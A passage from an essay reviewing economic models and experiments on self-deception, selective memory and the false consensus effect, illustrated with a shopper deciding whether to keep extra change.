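The same student could have a habit of being honest with herself or of forgetting poor marks. If she is usually honest, remembering no poor marks makes her so confident that forgetting one would be dangerous, so she stays honest. If she usually forgets, remembering no poor marks makes her only mildly confident, so forgetting is safe and she keeps doing it.

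Here, honesty is worth about 1.9 to her, averaged over good and bad news, while denial is worth about 0.7, mostly because students with no poor mark give up whenever the revision is hard. In the simpler example, where the cost was always 3, forgetting raised the average from 2.5 to 2.9. So self-deception can leave a person better off, but only if the doubt it casts on good news rarely stops a capable person from trying. Bénabou and Tirole give an example with two possible costs in which both honesty and denial are possible, and either can be better depending on the numbers.

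Bénabou and Tirole show that when forgetting takes no effort, whether people remember bad news depends on the strength of their present bias. People with a weak bias always remember it, people with a strong bias always forget it, and for those in between there are three equilibria: honesty, denial and partial forgetting. A small difference between two people, or a small change in one person's circumstances, can therefore produce a large difference in what they remember.

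Someone stuck with the worse habit may need outside help, such as a friend or therapist who keeps reminding her of what she would rather forget. Charles Darwin wrote down at once any fact that went against his theories, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

### Why people want beliefs and how they get them

The student wants to be confident because confidence will motivate her to work. People can deceive themselves in the same way for other reasons. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treated beliefs as goods that people both demand and produce.

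Some of the demand is for comfort. People who expect good health or a happy marriage enjoy expecting it, which economists call anticipatory utility. People also like to think of themselves as clever, attractive and good. Other beliefs are useful. Confidence helps people persevere, and believing in their own honesty or talent makes it easier to convince others of it. But false beliefs lead to worse decisions, whatever the motive for holding them, so people should deceive themselves most where mistakes do them little harm. Bénabou and Tirole mention voting as the usual example, since one vote almost never decides an election.

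People can produce the beliefs they want by avoiding information. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, refuse an accurate test for whether they will get it. People can also forget what they have learned, or remember it and reinterpret it. For example, a person who remembers bad news clearly might persuade herself that it came from an unreliable source. Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025) examine this kind of reinterpretation in *The motivated memory of noise*. Forgetting and reinterpreting have the same effect in the formal model, and λ can stand for either.

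Bénabou and Tirole also proposed ways to tell motivated beliefs from ordinary mistakes. A motivated belief should change direction when the person's needs change, whereas a built-in tendency to optimism would not. People gain from thinking themselves talented when success requires both talent and hard work, but they gain from doubting their talent when it could replace hard work, as in an exam that a gifted student might pass without revising. Some successful students do attribute their past results to luck.

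Clever and careful people should also be no less prone to self-deception, since they are good at finding reasons for what they want to believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more of them on gun control and climate change. If people projected their own views onto others only to save effort, careful thinkers should do it less on every topic.

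Varying when people acquire a motive can show at what stage it biases their beliefs. In a study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people received the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One represented the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each predicted, for money, what the judge had awarded. Their predictions were much further apart when they learned their side before reading the file than when they learned it afterward, and negotiations between those who knew their side beforehand often failed. Both groups had the same stake when they made their predictions, so the stake must have affected them mainly by changing how they read the evidence.

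### Learning one's values from one's own acts

People are often unsure how honest or generous they are. In *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), Bénabou and Tirole built a model in which people care about who they are and infer their values from their past choices. The shopper may remember for years that she once returned some extra change, but not whether she did it out of principle or because the cashier was looking at her. She can then treat the act as evidence about her character. If she knows this in advance, she has a reason to act well now.

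Suppose that half of all people have a strong conscience and always return extra money, while the other half return it half the time. Someone who doesn't know which kind she is starts with a 50% chance of having a strong conscience. If she returns the money, that chance rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 67%. If she keeps the money, the chance falls to zero. Keeping twenty pounds could therefore lower her self-image much more than returning it would raise it.

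Three quarters of people return the money and believe there is a 67% chance that they are honest, while the other quarter keep it and put that chance at 0%. The average belief is still 50%. If happiness rises in proportion to self-image, those who returned the money in order to feel honest have given it up without making people any happier on average, which Bénabou and Tirole call a treadmill.

In the 2002 model, people protect a belief by forgetting evidence against it. The 2011 model, in which they create evidence for it through their actions, is closer to the shopper's problem because her self-image depends on what she does with the money. In that model, she can also protect her self-image without deceiving herself, simply by returning the money.

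### Do people forget what they would rather not know?

Selective memory is the central premise of the 2002 model, and economists have tested it many times since. Most of what follows comes from *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023), a review of this work.

In an experiment Zimmermann published in 2020, participants took an intelligence test, estimated how they had done compared with others, and received feedback that was partly random. Two people with the same score could therefore get different news, so a difference in what they later believed or remembered couldn't simply reflect a difference in ability. Participants who gave a new estimate immediately responded to good and bad news alike. Among those who gave one a month later, people with good news were still more confident, while those with bad news had drifted back towards their original estimates. A separate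 group, asked to recall the feedback after a month, remembered good news more accurately than bad.

Soo Hong Chew, Wei Huang and Xiaojian Zhao (2020) showed 621 people the questions from an intelligence test they had taken months earlier, along with two they had never seen. Participants were six times as likely to remember that a wrong answer had been right as to remember that a right answer had been wrong. For the new questions, 56% "remembered" answering correctly and 9% incorrectly. Some of this may be sensible guessing, since a person who usually gets such questions right would guess that she got these right too. Even so, people seem to invent pleasant memories, which the 2002 model rules out.

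The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people forget bad news to keep themselves working. If they did, those with a stronger present bias should forget more of it. Chew and colleagues found that people with a stronger present bias had more false pleasant memories but didn't forget more of their wrong answers. A study of 1,292 gym members found that they misremembered how often they had gone, but the size of the error was unrelated to their present bias. People may distort their memories more for comfort or self-image than to overcome a weak will.

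Selective memory also occurs outside the laboratory. Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, describes a study of 239 managers of food and drink stores, whose bonuses depended on how their store ranked each quarter. Although they were offered money for accuracy, 68% recalled a better rank than they had achieved, and the errors grew as the true rank got worse. Managers who remembered a better rank also predicted better results.

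Three studies deal with moral behaviour, which is closer to the shopper's case:

- Ryan Carlson and colleagues asked people to divide money with a stranger and then to recall how much they had given. Those who had given less than they themselves considered fair remembered being more generous than they were. The error seemed to disappear when a computer had made the choice for them.
- Charlotte Saucet and Marie Claire Villeval found that people recalled the amounts better after choosing the fairer option, and again the difference vanished when a computer chose. The delay was only eight minutes.
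- Fabio Galeotti and colleagues let people cheat in a game of chance and tested their memory three weeks later. Cheaters misremembered more than a control group only if they had just heard that they could give some of the money back, and that they should if they had cheated.

The last result suggests that people forget bad behaviour when they need an excuse for their next decision, and not simply because the memory is unpleasant. The shopper also has a decision to make. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be selfish, so these studies can't fully rule out that selfish people differ in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

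In Zimmermann's experiment, selective memory largely disappeared when participants knew in advance that they would be asked again, or when they could earn much more for accurate recall. A study of investment decisions also found that large rewards removed the bias. This suggests that people often still have the unwelcome information in memory and can retrieve it if they have enough reason to. The effect of rewards fits the idea of a cost of forgetting, since participants lost more money if they remembered wrongly, but it also means that a researcher who pays well for accuracy may remove the effect she wants to measure.

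### Do people discount bad news when it arrives?

The evidence on discounting is weaker. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) ranked people by intelligence or attractiveness and asked them to estimate their rank. Each person then learned whether they ranked above or below another participant chosen at random, and estimated again. After good news, their estimates moved about as far as Bayes's rule required, but after bad news they moved too little. This difference between good and bad news disappeared when the rank came from a random number. At the end, people who thought they ranked high would pay to learn their true rank, while those who thought they ranked low would pay not to. Markus Möbius and colleagues found a similar pattern for intelligence, although their participants also reacted too little to good news.

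Seda Ertac, however, found that people reacted more strongly to bad news about their performance than to good news. Alexander Coutts found an asymmetry even on questions that had nothing to do with self-image, and argued that motive might not cause the asymmetry even when self-image is at stake.

Kai Barron's *Belief updating* (2021) tested whether money alone would produce the effect. A computer chose one of two urns, one with five blue and three red balls and the other with the colours reversed. Participants knew how likely each urn was to be chosen, saw five draws, and after each draw estimated the probability that it came from each urn. Some would receive a larger bonus if the computer had chosen a particular urn. They gave draws that favoured that urn the same weight as other draws, and on average their estimates were close to Bayes's rule.

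However, financial stakes did affect beliefs in an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou describes. Participants saw charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price, with a bonus for accuracy. "Farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, predicted higher prices than "bakers", who would earn more if it was low. The result may differ from Barron's because a price chart leaves more room for interpretation than Barron's urns, which left almost none.

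Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) offers some support for this. Participants again judged which urn a ball came from, but it could have come from either of two carts, whose urns had different mixtures of colours, so the same ball could point to different urns depending on the cart. A higher payment for one urn raised the estimates for it by only 1.7 percentage points overall. The effect was 8.4 points among the minority who settled on whichever cart best explained the ball and ignored the other, and close to zero among those who weighed up both. But room for interpretation doesn't explain all the differences, because a 2025 study of feedback about the self, which Qiao cites, found the opposite pattern. The asymmetry was strongest when people knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous.

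Michael Thaler designed a cleverer test that doesn't require calculating how far people should move their beliefs. He asked people to guess numbers on political and neutral topics, choosing each guess so that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below it. They then received a message saying that the truth was above or below their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Either message was as likely to come from one source as the other, so its content gave people no reason to trust or distrust the source. People mostly understood this on neutral topics, but on nine of ten political topics they trusted messages that suited their party more than messages that didn't. The shopper does something similar if she decides that her colleagues were only boasting.

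People can also have motivated beliefs about a group. Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2025), in *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes*, found that people were about as biased about their group's results as about their own, and that trading in a market did not correct this. In an earlier version, as Bénabou describes it, teams of six competed for a prize by solving puzzles. But Kogan and colleagues attributed the bias largely to the pleasure of anticipating a good result, not to self-image. Their participants hoped for a good result from their group, whereas the shopper only hopes that there are many other keepers.

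### From beliefs about oneself to beliefs about others

In the shopper's case, the bad news is what her colleagues said, λ is the chance that she remembers it and takes it seriously, and q is the chance that she never heard any such news. Bénabou and Tirole wrote that their account of memory could apply wherever people want to hold certain beliefs, so this part of the extension is consistent with their paper.

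The student misleads her later self to help it resist a temptation, but this motive doesn't explain the shopper's belief. If the shopper had the same motive, she would persuade herself that almost everyone returns the money, since this would make it harder to keep it. To explain why she believes the opposite, the extension has to rely on her wish for comfort or a good self-image.

The formula also has a surprising consequence for the false consensus effect. Suppose everyone has an even chance of hearing evidence like the shopper's. People who remember such evidence put the share of keepers at 25%, and people who can be sure they heard none put it at 60%. Returners always remember the evidence if they hear it, and keepers remember it one time in five. The example leaves out what people learn from their own choice, to isolate the effect of forgetting.

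| Who heard the evidence | Keepers' average estimate | Returners' average estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 25% | 16 |
| No one | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| Half of each group | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0 |
| Half of each group, and keepers trust their memory completely | 56.5% | 42.5% | 14 |

In an ordinary survey, where keepers and returners have had similar experiences, keepers who fully understood their own forgetfulness would show no false consensus effect, because those who forgot would guess too high and those who had nothing to forget would guess too low, and these errors would cancel out. Selective forgetting can widen the gap between keepers' and returners' guesses there only if keepers are at least partly naive about it. A researcher who gives everyone the same unwelcome evidence should find a gap whether or not keepers are naive.

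Such an experiment usually lasts less than an hour, which leaves little time to forget. Zimmermann found no difference between good and bad news immediately after the feedback, although Saucet and Villeval found some selective recall after only eight minutes. In most experiments, people who want to excuse themselves would therefore have to discount the evidence as it arrives. Results on whether people do this are mixed, even for beliefs about intelligence.

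The 2002 model also gives the shopper no reason to care how many other people keep the money. Bénabou and Tirole touched on a reason in 2016, when they wrote that other people's good behaviour threatens someone who has behaved badly, because she can no longer blame the situation. In their 2006 work on honour and stigma, the judgement an act attracts depends explicitly on how many others do it.

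## Why a belief about other people's choices can excuse one's own

If the shopper has a reason to believe that most people keep extra change, it is that the belief makes it easier for her to keep the money, or to live with having kept it. Beliefs about other people could do this in three ways. If she thinks the shop would cheat her, taking its money may seem fair. If she thinks few people return extra change, she may feel that no rule obliges her to. If she thinks nearly everyone keeps it, keeping it reveals little about her character.

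### Why a person with a conscience wants an excuse

*Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) describes a person who treats morality as a constraint on pursuing her own interest. She pursues that interest whenever she can believe that doing so is acceptable, so an excuse is useful to her. A person who cared about nobody else would need no excuse. Someone who simply wanted others to do well would have no use for a false one, because it would lead her to do harm she wants to avoid.

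Suppose keeping the money is worth v to the shopper, where v is between 0 and 1, and does harm of 1 if the cashier has to make up the shortfall from her wages. The shopper thinks this will happen with probability q. If she has moral preferences, she subtracts the expected harm, so keeping the money is worth v − q to her. If she has moral constraints, she enjoys the full v as long as q is no higher than some limit, and refuses the money if q is above it. When the limit equals v, the two kinds of shopper make the same choice at every value of q, so even someone who knew their beliefs couldn't tell them apart by their choices.

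They differ in what they want to know. Suppose v is 0.5 and both can find out as much or as little as they like for free.

| Initial chance of harm | Kind of shopper | Chance that she keeps the money | Chance that she does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Moral preferences | 60% | 0% |
| 40% | Moral constraints | 100% | 40% |
| 70% | Moral preferences | 30% | 0% |
| 70% | Moral constraints | 60% | 30% |

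The shopper with moral preferences always finds out whether the cashier will have to pay. The constrained shopper asks nothing when the chance that the cashier will have to pay is 40%, because an answer could only take away her permission. When the chance is 70%, she needs some reassurance and looks for a source that gives it as often as possible. She might ask a friend who always says "no" when the cashier won't have to pay, but also says "no" in three out of seven cases when the cashier will. A "no" from this friend lowers the chance of harm to exactly 50%, which is low enough for the shopper to stop asking.

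She has still reasoned correctly from what she heard. Over many such cases, her beliefs would be right on average, like those of people who fully allowed for their own forgetting. Rabin saw this as a limit of his model because he suspected that a society's beliefs usually lean towards what suits its members. In a 1994 model, he had also let people misjudge the evidence. In that model, a person who convinces herself that wearing fur is acceptable makes it easier for her neighbours to convince themselves.

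The constrained shopper must also not feel responsible for how she gathers information. If she felt as obliged to inquire honestly as to act honestly, she would behave like the shopper with moral preferences. People seem to differ in this. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* reports experiments with over 9,000 participants, in which 30% preferred to limit their ability to distort their beliefs, while over 40% preferred to enable it, even at a cost. Someone with purely moral preferences would seem to have no reason to pay for that.

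### Reciprocity

Many people think it fair to treat others as others treat them. A shopper who would never take money from an honest shop may feel entitled to take it from one she believes overcharges its customers, so she has a motive to believe this. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, study this as strategic cynicism, or believing the worst of another person because it excuses treating them selfishly. In one example, an employer who would gain from laying off a worker finds it easier if he believes the worker has probably done something to deserve it. In another, a leader who wants a neighbour's land persuades himself that the neighbour is planning to attack. He can then also tell himself that he is striking first to protect himself.

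Reciprocity depends on the character of whoever bears the loss. The shopper's colleagues don't own the shop, so their habits give her no grounds for punishing it. Reciprocity therefore can't explain much of the false consensus effect in the 1977 stories, where people estimated the choices of peers they had no chance to harm. It is more relevant when people judge the person they might take from. In a game reported in *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015), players who could take more were more likely to think the other player was corrupt.

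### Norms that bind only if others obey them

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that many people follow a social norm only if they believe that most of the relevant people obey it (an empirical belief) and that most of them disapprove of breaking it (a normative belief). These people are conditional norm-followers, and they no longer feel bound by the norm if they come to doubt either belief.

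Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019), in *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, used this idea to model how people excuse lying for money. The published version, *It's not a lie if you believe the norm does not apply* (2023), calls this a dual-self model. The same reasoning applies to the shopper. Some people always return extra money, some always keep it, and the rest are conditional norm-followers like her. She doesn't know whether most people return the money, or whether most disapprove of keeping it.

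Suppose there is a 40% chance that most people return the money. If they do, there is a 90% chance that most people also disapprove of keeping it. If most people keep it, the chance is still 80%, since people can disapprove of what they do themselves. (These numbers are invented.)

| What most people do | What most people think of keeping the money | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Return it | Wrong | 36% |
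| Return it | Acceptable | 4% |
| Keep it | Wrong | 48% |
| Keep it | Acceptable | 12% |

The norm binds her only in the first row. Suppose keeping the money gives her 5 units of satisfaction, but guilt takes away 10 if the norm binds. She will then keep the money if she thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the norm binds.

As in the 2002 model, one self forms the belief and a later self acts on it. The earlier self cares only about the money. If she knows the temptation is coming, she adopts a false belief if and only if it would change what the later self does. The later self suspects nothing and reasons correctly from the belief she has. Suppose the first row is true and the earlier self has considered either what most people do or what they approve of, but not both.

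| Belief the later self starts from | Chance that the norm binds | Expected guilt | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people return it (true) | 36/40 = 90% | 9 | Returns it |
| Most people keep it (false) | 0% | 0 | Keeps it |
| Most people disapprove of keeping it (true) | 36/84 = 43% | 4.3 | Keeps it |
| Most people find keeping it acceptable (false) | 0% | 0 | Keeps it |

If she has considered what people do, she must convince herself that most of them keep the money. If she has considered only what they approve of, she can accept that most disapprove and keep the money anyway, because people may do things they disapprove of. This difference depends on how likely general disapproval is when most people keep the money. If that chance were only 10%, knowing that most people disapprove would put the chance that the norm binds at 86%, and she would have to distort that belief too. Bicchieri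 and colleagues tested this in a follow-up experiment and found that people infer disapproval from honest behaviour more readily than they infer honest behaviour from disapproval. In their main experiment, consistent with the model, people who expected a chance to lie distorted their beliefs about how common lying was, but not about how many people disapproved of it.

In Rabin's 1994 model, by contrast, people feel bad about doing what they believe to be immoral, and they find it harder to think an act moral when society condemns it. This implies that they would mainly distort their beliefs about what others approve of. People may instead copy the majority without any moral feeling, as they do when they drive on the left. Bicchieri and colleagues conceded that this explanation would also fit their results, but thought it implausible for lying, which most societies condemn.

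### What a common act reveals about a person

Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) models how people judge character from good deeds. Suppose people differ in how much they value doing good, only those above some threshold give, and others see only whether a person gave. The honour of giving is how far the givers' average value lies above the population's average, and the stigma of not giving is how far the non-givers' average lies below it. The stigma is severe when almost everyone gives, because only the least generous refuse, and slight when hardly anyone gives, because non-givers are then close to average.

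As in the 2011 model, the observer can also be the person's own later self, so the shopper could worry about stigma even at a self-checkout machine with nobody watching. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) note in their review of this research, *Identity as Self-Image*, that self-image also affects private decisions, such as gifts to charity.

If every value from 0 to 1 is equally common and a share t of people do not give, then the average value is t/2 among non-givers and (1 + t)/2 among givers. A non-giver's expected value is 0.1 if 20% of people do not give, and 0.4 if 80% do not. The shopper can therefore think much better of herself for keeping the money if she believes that most people keep it. But she would also think better of herself for returning it, since a giver's expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so the belief comforts her if she keeps the money but doesn't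 change her incentive to return it.

Bénabou and Tirole show that the gap changes when some values are more common than others. The table adds two examples, one where higher values are steadily more common, so few people are very selfish, and one where they are steadily less common, so few people are very generous.

| How values are distributed | Believed share of keepers | Keeper's expected value | Returner's expected value | Gap |
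|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 20% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| All equally common | 80% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Few very selfish people | 20% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Few very selfish people | 80% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Few very generous people | 20% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Few very generous people | 80% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

When few people are very selfish, as with crime, Bénabou and Tirole expect people to care most about avoiding stigma. The shopper then has less to lose by keeping the money if she believes many others keep it. When few people are very generous, as with donating an organ, honour matters more, and believing that most people refuse makes the good deed more attractive.

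The table also shows a weakness in using image to explain the false consensus effect. Returners also gain from believing that most people keep the money, because returning it then looks exceptional. When all values are equally common, they gain as much as keepers do (0.3), so both groups should exaggerate the number of keepers equally and give the same estimates. The effect should appear only where few people are very selfish, because keepers then gain more, and it should reverse where few are very generous, because returners then gain more.

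People sometimes flatter themselves by comparison with others. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in which about 1,300 people put environmental performance near the top of what mattered to them in a car and social status near the bottom. They reversed the order when asked what their neighbours cared about.

Some concerns about image even give liars a reason to believe that others are honest. Suppose people roll a die in private and win money by reporting a five. If 20% of those who roll another number lie, half of all reported fives are true, but if 80% lie, only a fifth are. A liar who wants others to believe her report therefore benefits when most people are honest. Bicchieri and colleagues show that in such a model people would, if anything, persuade themselves that most others tell the truth.

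### A conflict between what she wants and what she knows

The shopper's problem can be reduced to a few invented numbers. Keeping the money is worth 5 to her. Her guilt is 10 times the share of people she believes return it, so she feels worse the more she thinks others return it. Going by the evidence, that share is 0.6. She can believe something else, but this costs her 20 times the square of the distortion, in mental effort and the risk of being wrong. If she believes that a share s of people return the money, keeping it is worth

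5 − 10s − 20(s − 0.6)²,

and returning it is worth 0. If she accepts the evidence, keeping the money is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so she returns it. But she does best by lowering s until any further saving in guilt would cost more than it gained, which happens at s = 0.35. Keeping the money is then worth 5 − 3.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, so she keeps it.

Suppose that other people face the same guilt and the same cost of distortion, but value the money at anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally common. If everyone accepted the evidence, 60% would return the money, as the evidence indicates, but distortion changes that share.

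| Value of the money | Share of people | Choice if they accept the evidence | Choice if they can distort it | Estimated share of keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.75 | 47.5% | Return | Return | 40% |
| 4.75 to 6 | 12.5% | Return | Keep | 65% |
| Above 6 | 40% | Keep | Keep | 65% |

Keepers estimate that 65% of people keep the money and returners estimate 40%, though all of them had the same evidence. The true figure is now 52.5%, so each group overestimates how many people share its choice, as students did with the "Repent" board. In a survey, this would look the same as a false consensus effect with another cause. If two people start from a uniform prior, make different choices, and each know one other person's choice as well as their own, their estimates should also differ by 25 points.

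The people in the last row would have kept the money anyway, and distort their beliefs only to feel less guilty. In the dual-self model, they would have no reason to distort their beliefs, because the earlier self cares only about the money. Preventing distortion should therefore make people more honest if they use it to permit themselves something they would otherwise not do, but should change only their beliefs, not their behaviour, if they use it just for comfort.

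Clearer evidence makes beliefs harder to distort. If the penalty were 100 times the squared distortion instead of 20 times, the best belief for a shopper who keeps the money would be that 55% of people return it. Keeping it would then be worth −0.75, so she would return it.

### The wish to think well of others

So far, the shopper has had nothing to gain from believing that people are honest. But people may also enjoy thinking well of others, and Ging-Jehli and colleagues built a model in which this enjoyment works against the wish for an excuse.

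In the model, Ann divides a sum of money between herself and Bob, and can take at most a share K. Bob may be deserving or undeserving. Ann is glad when he gets money, and more so if he deserves it. She can distort her belief about him, but this burdens her psychologically and reduces her payment for accuracy. Suppose that money for a deserving Bob is worth 0.8 as much to her as money for herself, and money for an undeserving Bob 0.2 as much. The true chance that he is undeserving is 50%, and her total loss from a distortion is the square of its size. Ann then takes as much as she can, and her best belief is that Bob is undeserving with probability 0.5 − 0.3(1 − K).

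| Who estimates | Estimated chance that Bob is undeserving |
|---|---|
| Ann, if she can take up to 60% | 38% |
| Ann, if she can take up to 90% | 47% |
| A neutral observer | 50% |

Ann gets more pleasure from what she leaves for Bob if she thinks he deserves it, so the more she has to leave him, the stronger her reason to think well of him. She therefore thinks worse of Bob when she can take more. This is a relative bias, meaning a difference between people with different motives. But she never thinks worse of him than the observer does, so her absolute bias, which is her distance from the truth or from a neutral observer's belief, is always in Bob's favour.

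Ging-Jehli and colleagues offer this as one possible model and acknowledge that other models might give different predictions. The predictions depend largely on how concern for others affects a person. She gains by thinking badly of others if her concern makes her feel guilty when she takes from them, but if it makes her enjoy what they receive, thinking badly of them spoils that enjoyment.

Suppose that everyone in the shopper's example also enjoys believing that people are honest, and that this pleasure is worth 10 times the share they believe return the money. Keepers feel both this pleasure and guilt, which cancel out, so they accept the evidence and estimate that 40% of people are keepers. Returners feel only the pleasure, and lower their estimate to 15%. The gap is still 25 points, but now it comes entirely from the returners' optimism. Motivated beliefs could therefore produce a false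 consensus effect even if nobody had excused themselves by thinking badly of others.

### Predictions that separate motive from projection

To tell motive from projection, researchers need to change something that should matter only if people have a motive.

| What the experimenter varies | Projection without a motive | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the estimator can gain from keeping the money, when the people she judges are in the same situation as before | No change | A higher estimate of keepers if she can gain |
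| Whether she learns of the temptation before or after weighing the evidence | No difference | More distortion if she learns of it before |
| Whether she can see free evidence about others | She looks at it | She avoids it if her present belief already excuses her |
| Whether she judges the person she would harm or a similar stranger | The same estimate | A worse opinion of the person she would harm, if reciprocity is the excuse |
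| Whether she estimates what others do or what they approve of | Both estimates lean towards her own choice or view | In the dual-self model, she distorts only the belief that stands in her way |

The first comparison is flawed because people who can gain may become more inclined to keep the money and then project this inclination onto others, forgetting that others don't have the same opportunity. They would be making an egocentric error without wanting an excuse. The second comparison avoids this problem if everyone knows about the temptation by the time they answer, as everyone knew their side in Babcock's lawsuit study. Rabin's practical lesson from the same idea was to have people think through moral questions before they know where their own interest lies.

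Refusing free evidence is also a good sign of motive, but only if reading it takes no effort, since people who project to save effort might otherwise skip it too. Adding neutral observers lets researchers measure absolute bias and tell whether tempted people think too badly of others or untempted people think too well of them. The wording of the question also matters. If a person needs to believe only that fewer than 75% of people are honest, she might lower her estimate from 80% to 60%. A researcher who asked whether most people are honest would miss this change, because the person would answer yes at either estimate.

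None of these comparisons would detect some motives. Bénabou and Henkel point out that people seek the company of those who resemble them and avoid those whose opinions or conduct threaten their view of themselves. A shopper who chose her friends partly to protect her view of herself might honestly estimate other people's choices from those of the people she knows. In an experiment, her estimate would look like ordinary projection, because her motive had affected it earlier, through her choice of friends.

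## Do people give their own choice too much weight when they know what others chose?

Suppose the shopper learns that twenty other customers received too much change and all of them kept it. Her own choice is now only one of twenty-one pieces of evidence. If it still strongly affects her estimate, she isn't inferring correctly. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly with choices that nobody needs to excuse, so their results mainly help show whether people are making inferences or projecting egocentrically.

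Someone who starts with a uniform prior and knows that k of n people kept the money should estimate the share of keepers at (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the shopper keeps the money, she knows of 21 keepers out of 21 people, counting herself, and should estimate 22/23, or 95.7%. If she returns it, she knows of 20 keepers out of 21 and should estimate 21/23, or 91.3%. Her own choice should therefore move her estimate by 4.3 points, compared with 33 points if she knew nothing about anyone else.

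### Twenty people who all agreed

Krueger and Clement came close to running this test. They told 222 students at two American universities about the 1977 sandwich-board study and asked them to estimate how many of the Stanford students had agreed to wear the board. The 222 students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then learned of three who had agreed, and finally of 20. They made a new estimate each time and also said whether they would have worn the board themselves.

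| Others who had all agreed | Correct estimate for those who would wear it | Correct estimate for those who would refuse | Correct gap (points) | Actual gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 4.3 | 14.9 |

Compared with what a uniform prior implies, the gap between the two groups' estimates was too narrow at the start, about right after three people, and more than three times too wide after 20. The estimates were also far too low. After hearing of 20 people who had all agreed, students who would have worn the board put the share who would agree at 66.7%, and those who would have refused put it at 51.8%.

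Part of the problem is that people learn too little from any sample. Another 97 students did the same exercise with an urn of 100 red and blue chips, knowing that every mixture was equally likely. After seeing one blue chip, three quarters of them still guessed that 50% of the chips were blue, when the correct answer was 67%. After 20 blue chips in a row, their average guess was 83.6%, when it should have been 95.5%. Psychologists call this conservatism, and it would stop the gap from closing even if people gave their own choice no extra weight. But it doesn't explain why people's own choices mattered so much more than a stranger's. The students' own choices were associated with a 20-point difference in their estimates, while hearing that one stranger had agreed made no significant difference.

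A more charitable reading is that the two groups began with different knowledge. Suppose that students who would wear the board started at 56% and those who would refuse started at 36%, and that both groups held their beliefs as firmly as if they had seen about 60 people's choices. Correct updating would then take them to 58% and 39% after three people, and 67% and 52% after 20. Their actual answers were about 57% and 40%, then 67% and 52%, so the students may have handled the new evidence quite well.

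Even so, the inference account can't explain the 20-point gap between the groups at the start, because a person's own choice should move a belief that firm by less than two points. The rest of the gap would have to come from something else, such as having different circles of friends or giving their own choice too much weight.

### One's own answer against a stranger's

A simpler test gives people just one other person's answer to consider alongside their own. Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and how many people would agree. A computer then showed each student someone else's answer. It appeared to pick this answer at random from earlier participants, but the researchers had decided beforehand which answer each student would see. The students guessed that person's estimate of how many people would agree,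 then gave their own estimate again.

When a student's answer differed from the stranger's, the student knew of one yes and one no, so the estimates should have matched whichever answer was the student's own. But students who had agreed estimated 58.9%, and those who had disagreed estimated 47.2%. Across all the students, their own answer made a difference of 21 points, and the stranger's made a difference of less than 10.

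The students had noticed the stranger's answer. They thought that a stranger who agreed would estimate 66% and that one who disagreed would estimate 48%, a gap about as large as the one in the students' own estimates. They expected other people to project but still didn't correct their own estimates, so the bias doesn't seem to be only a failure to notice evidence about others.

### Warnings and feedback

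The remaining experiment tested whether people would stop giving their own choice too much weight if they were told about the bias. In it, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many adults would agree with each. Some students first read an explanation of the bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, some got both kinds of help, and some got neither.

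On every one of the 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. The average gap was 12.7 points with no help, 12.0 with the warning, 10.9 with feedback and 9.1 with both, but this decline was not statistically significant.

To measure how much of the gap was truly false, Krueger and Clement subtracted the true percentage from each student's estimates and correlated these errors with the student's own answers. People who used their own answers correctly would have a correlation of about zero. People who ignored their own answers would tend to have a negative correlation, because they would underestimate support for popular answers, and most people's own answers are usually popular. The average correlation was 0.16, and neither kind of help reduced it.

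Projection made the students slightly more accurate. The correlation between their estimates and the true percentages was 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. But students with unusual answers projected just as much as students with typical ones. None of them seemed to know how typical they were, so the most unusual students made the most biased estimates.

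Feedback reduced the size of the average error from about 22 points to 19. But this is a weak test of how people use evidence, because knowing the true percentage of poetry lovers helps very little in estimating how many people are afraid of spiders. The students mostly didn't use the feedback to correct a general habit, though they could have.

### A paid experiment in which the effect disappeared

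Engelmann and Strobel (2001) got the opposite result in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*. Groups of 16 people made a series of choices between two options, such as taking their earnings that day or waiting a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, each person saw what four randomly selected members of the group had chosen. They then estimated the choices of the other 11 and earned money for accuracy.

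People gave their own choice some weight, but in all five sessions they gave it less than they gave the choice of a stranger they had been shown. This is the reverse of a truly false consensus effect. The researchers could not test for a false effect in the rounds without information, because people who choose differently in those rounds have different evidence.

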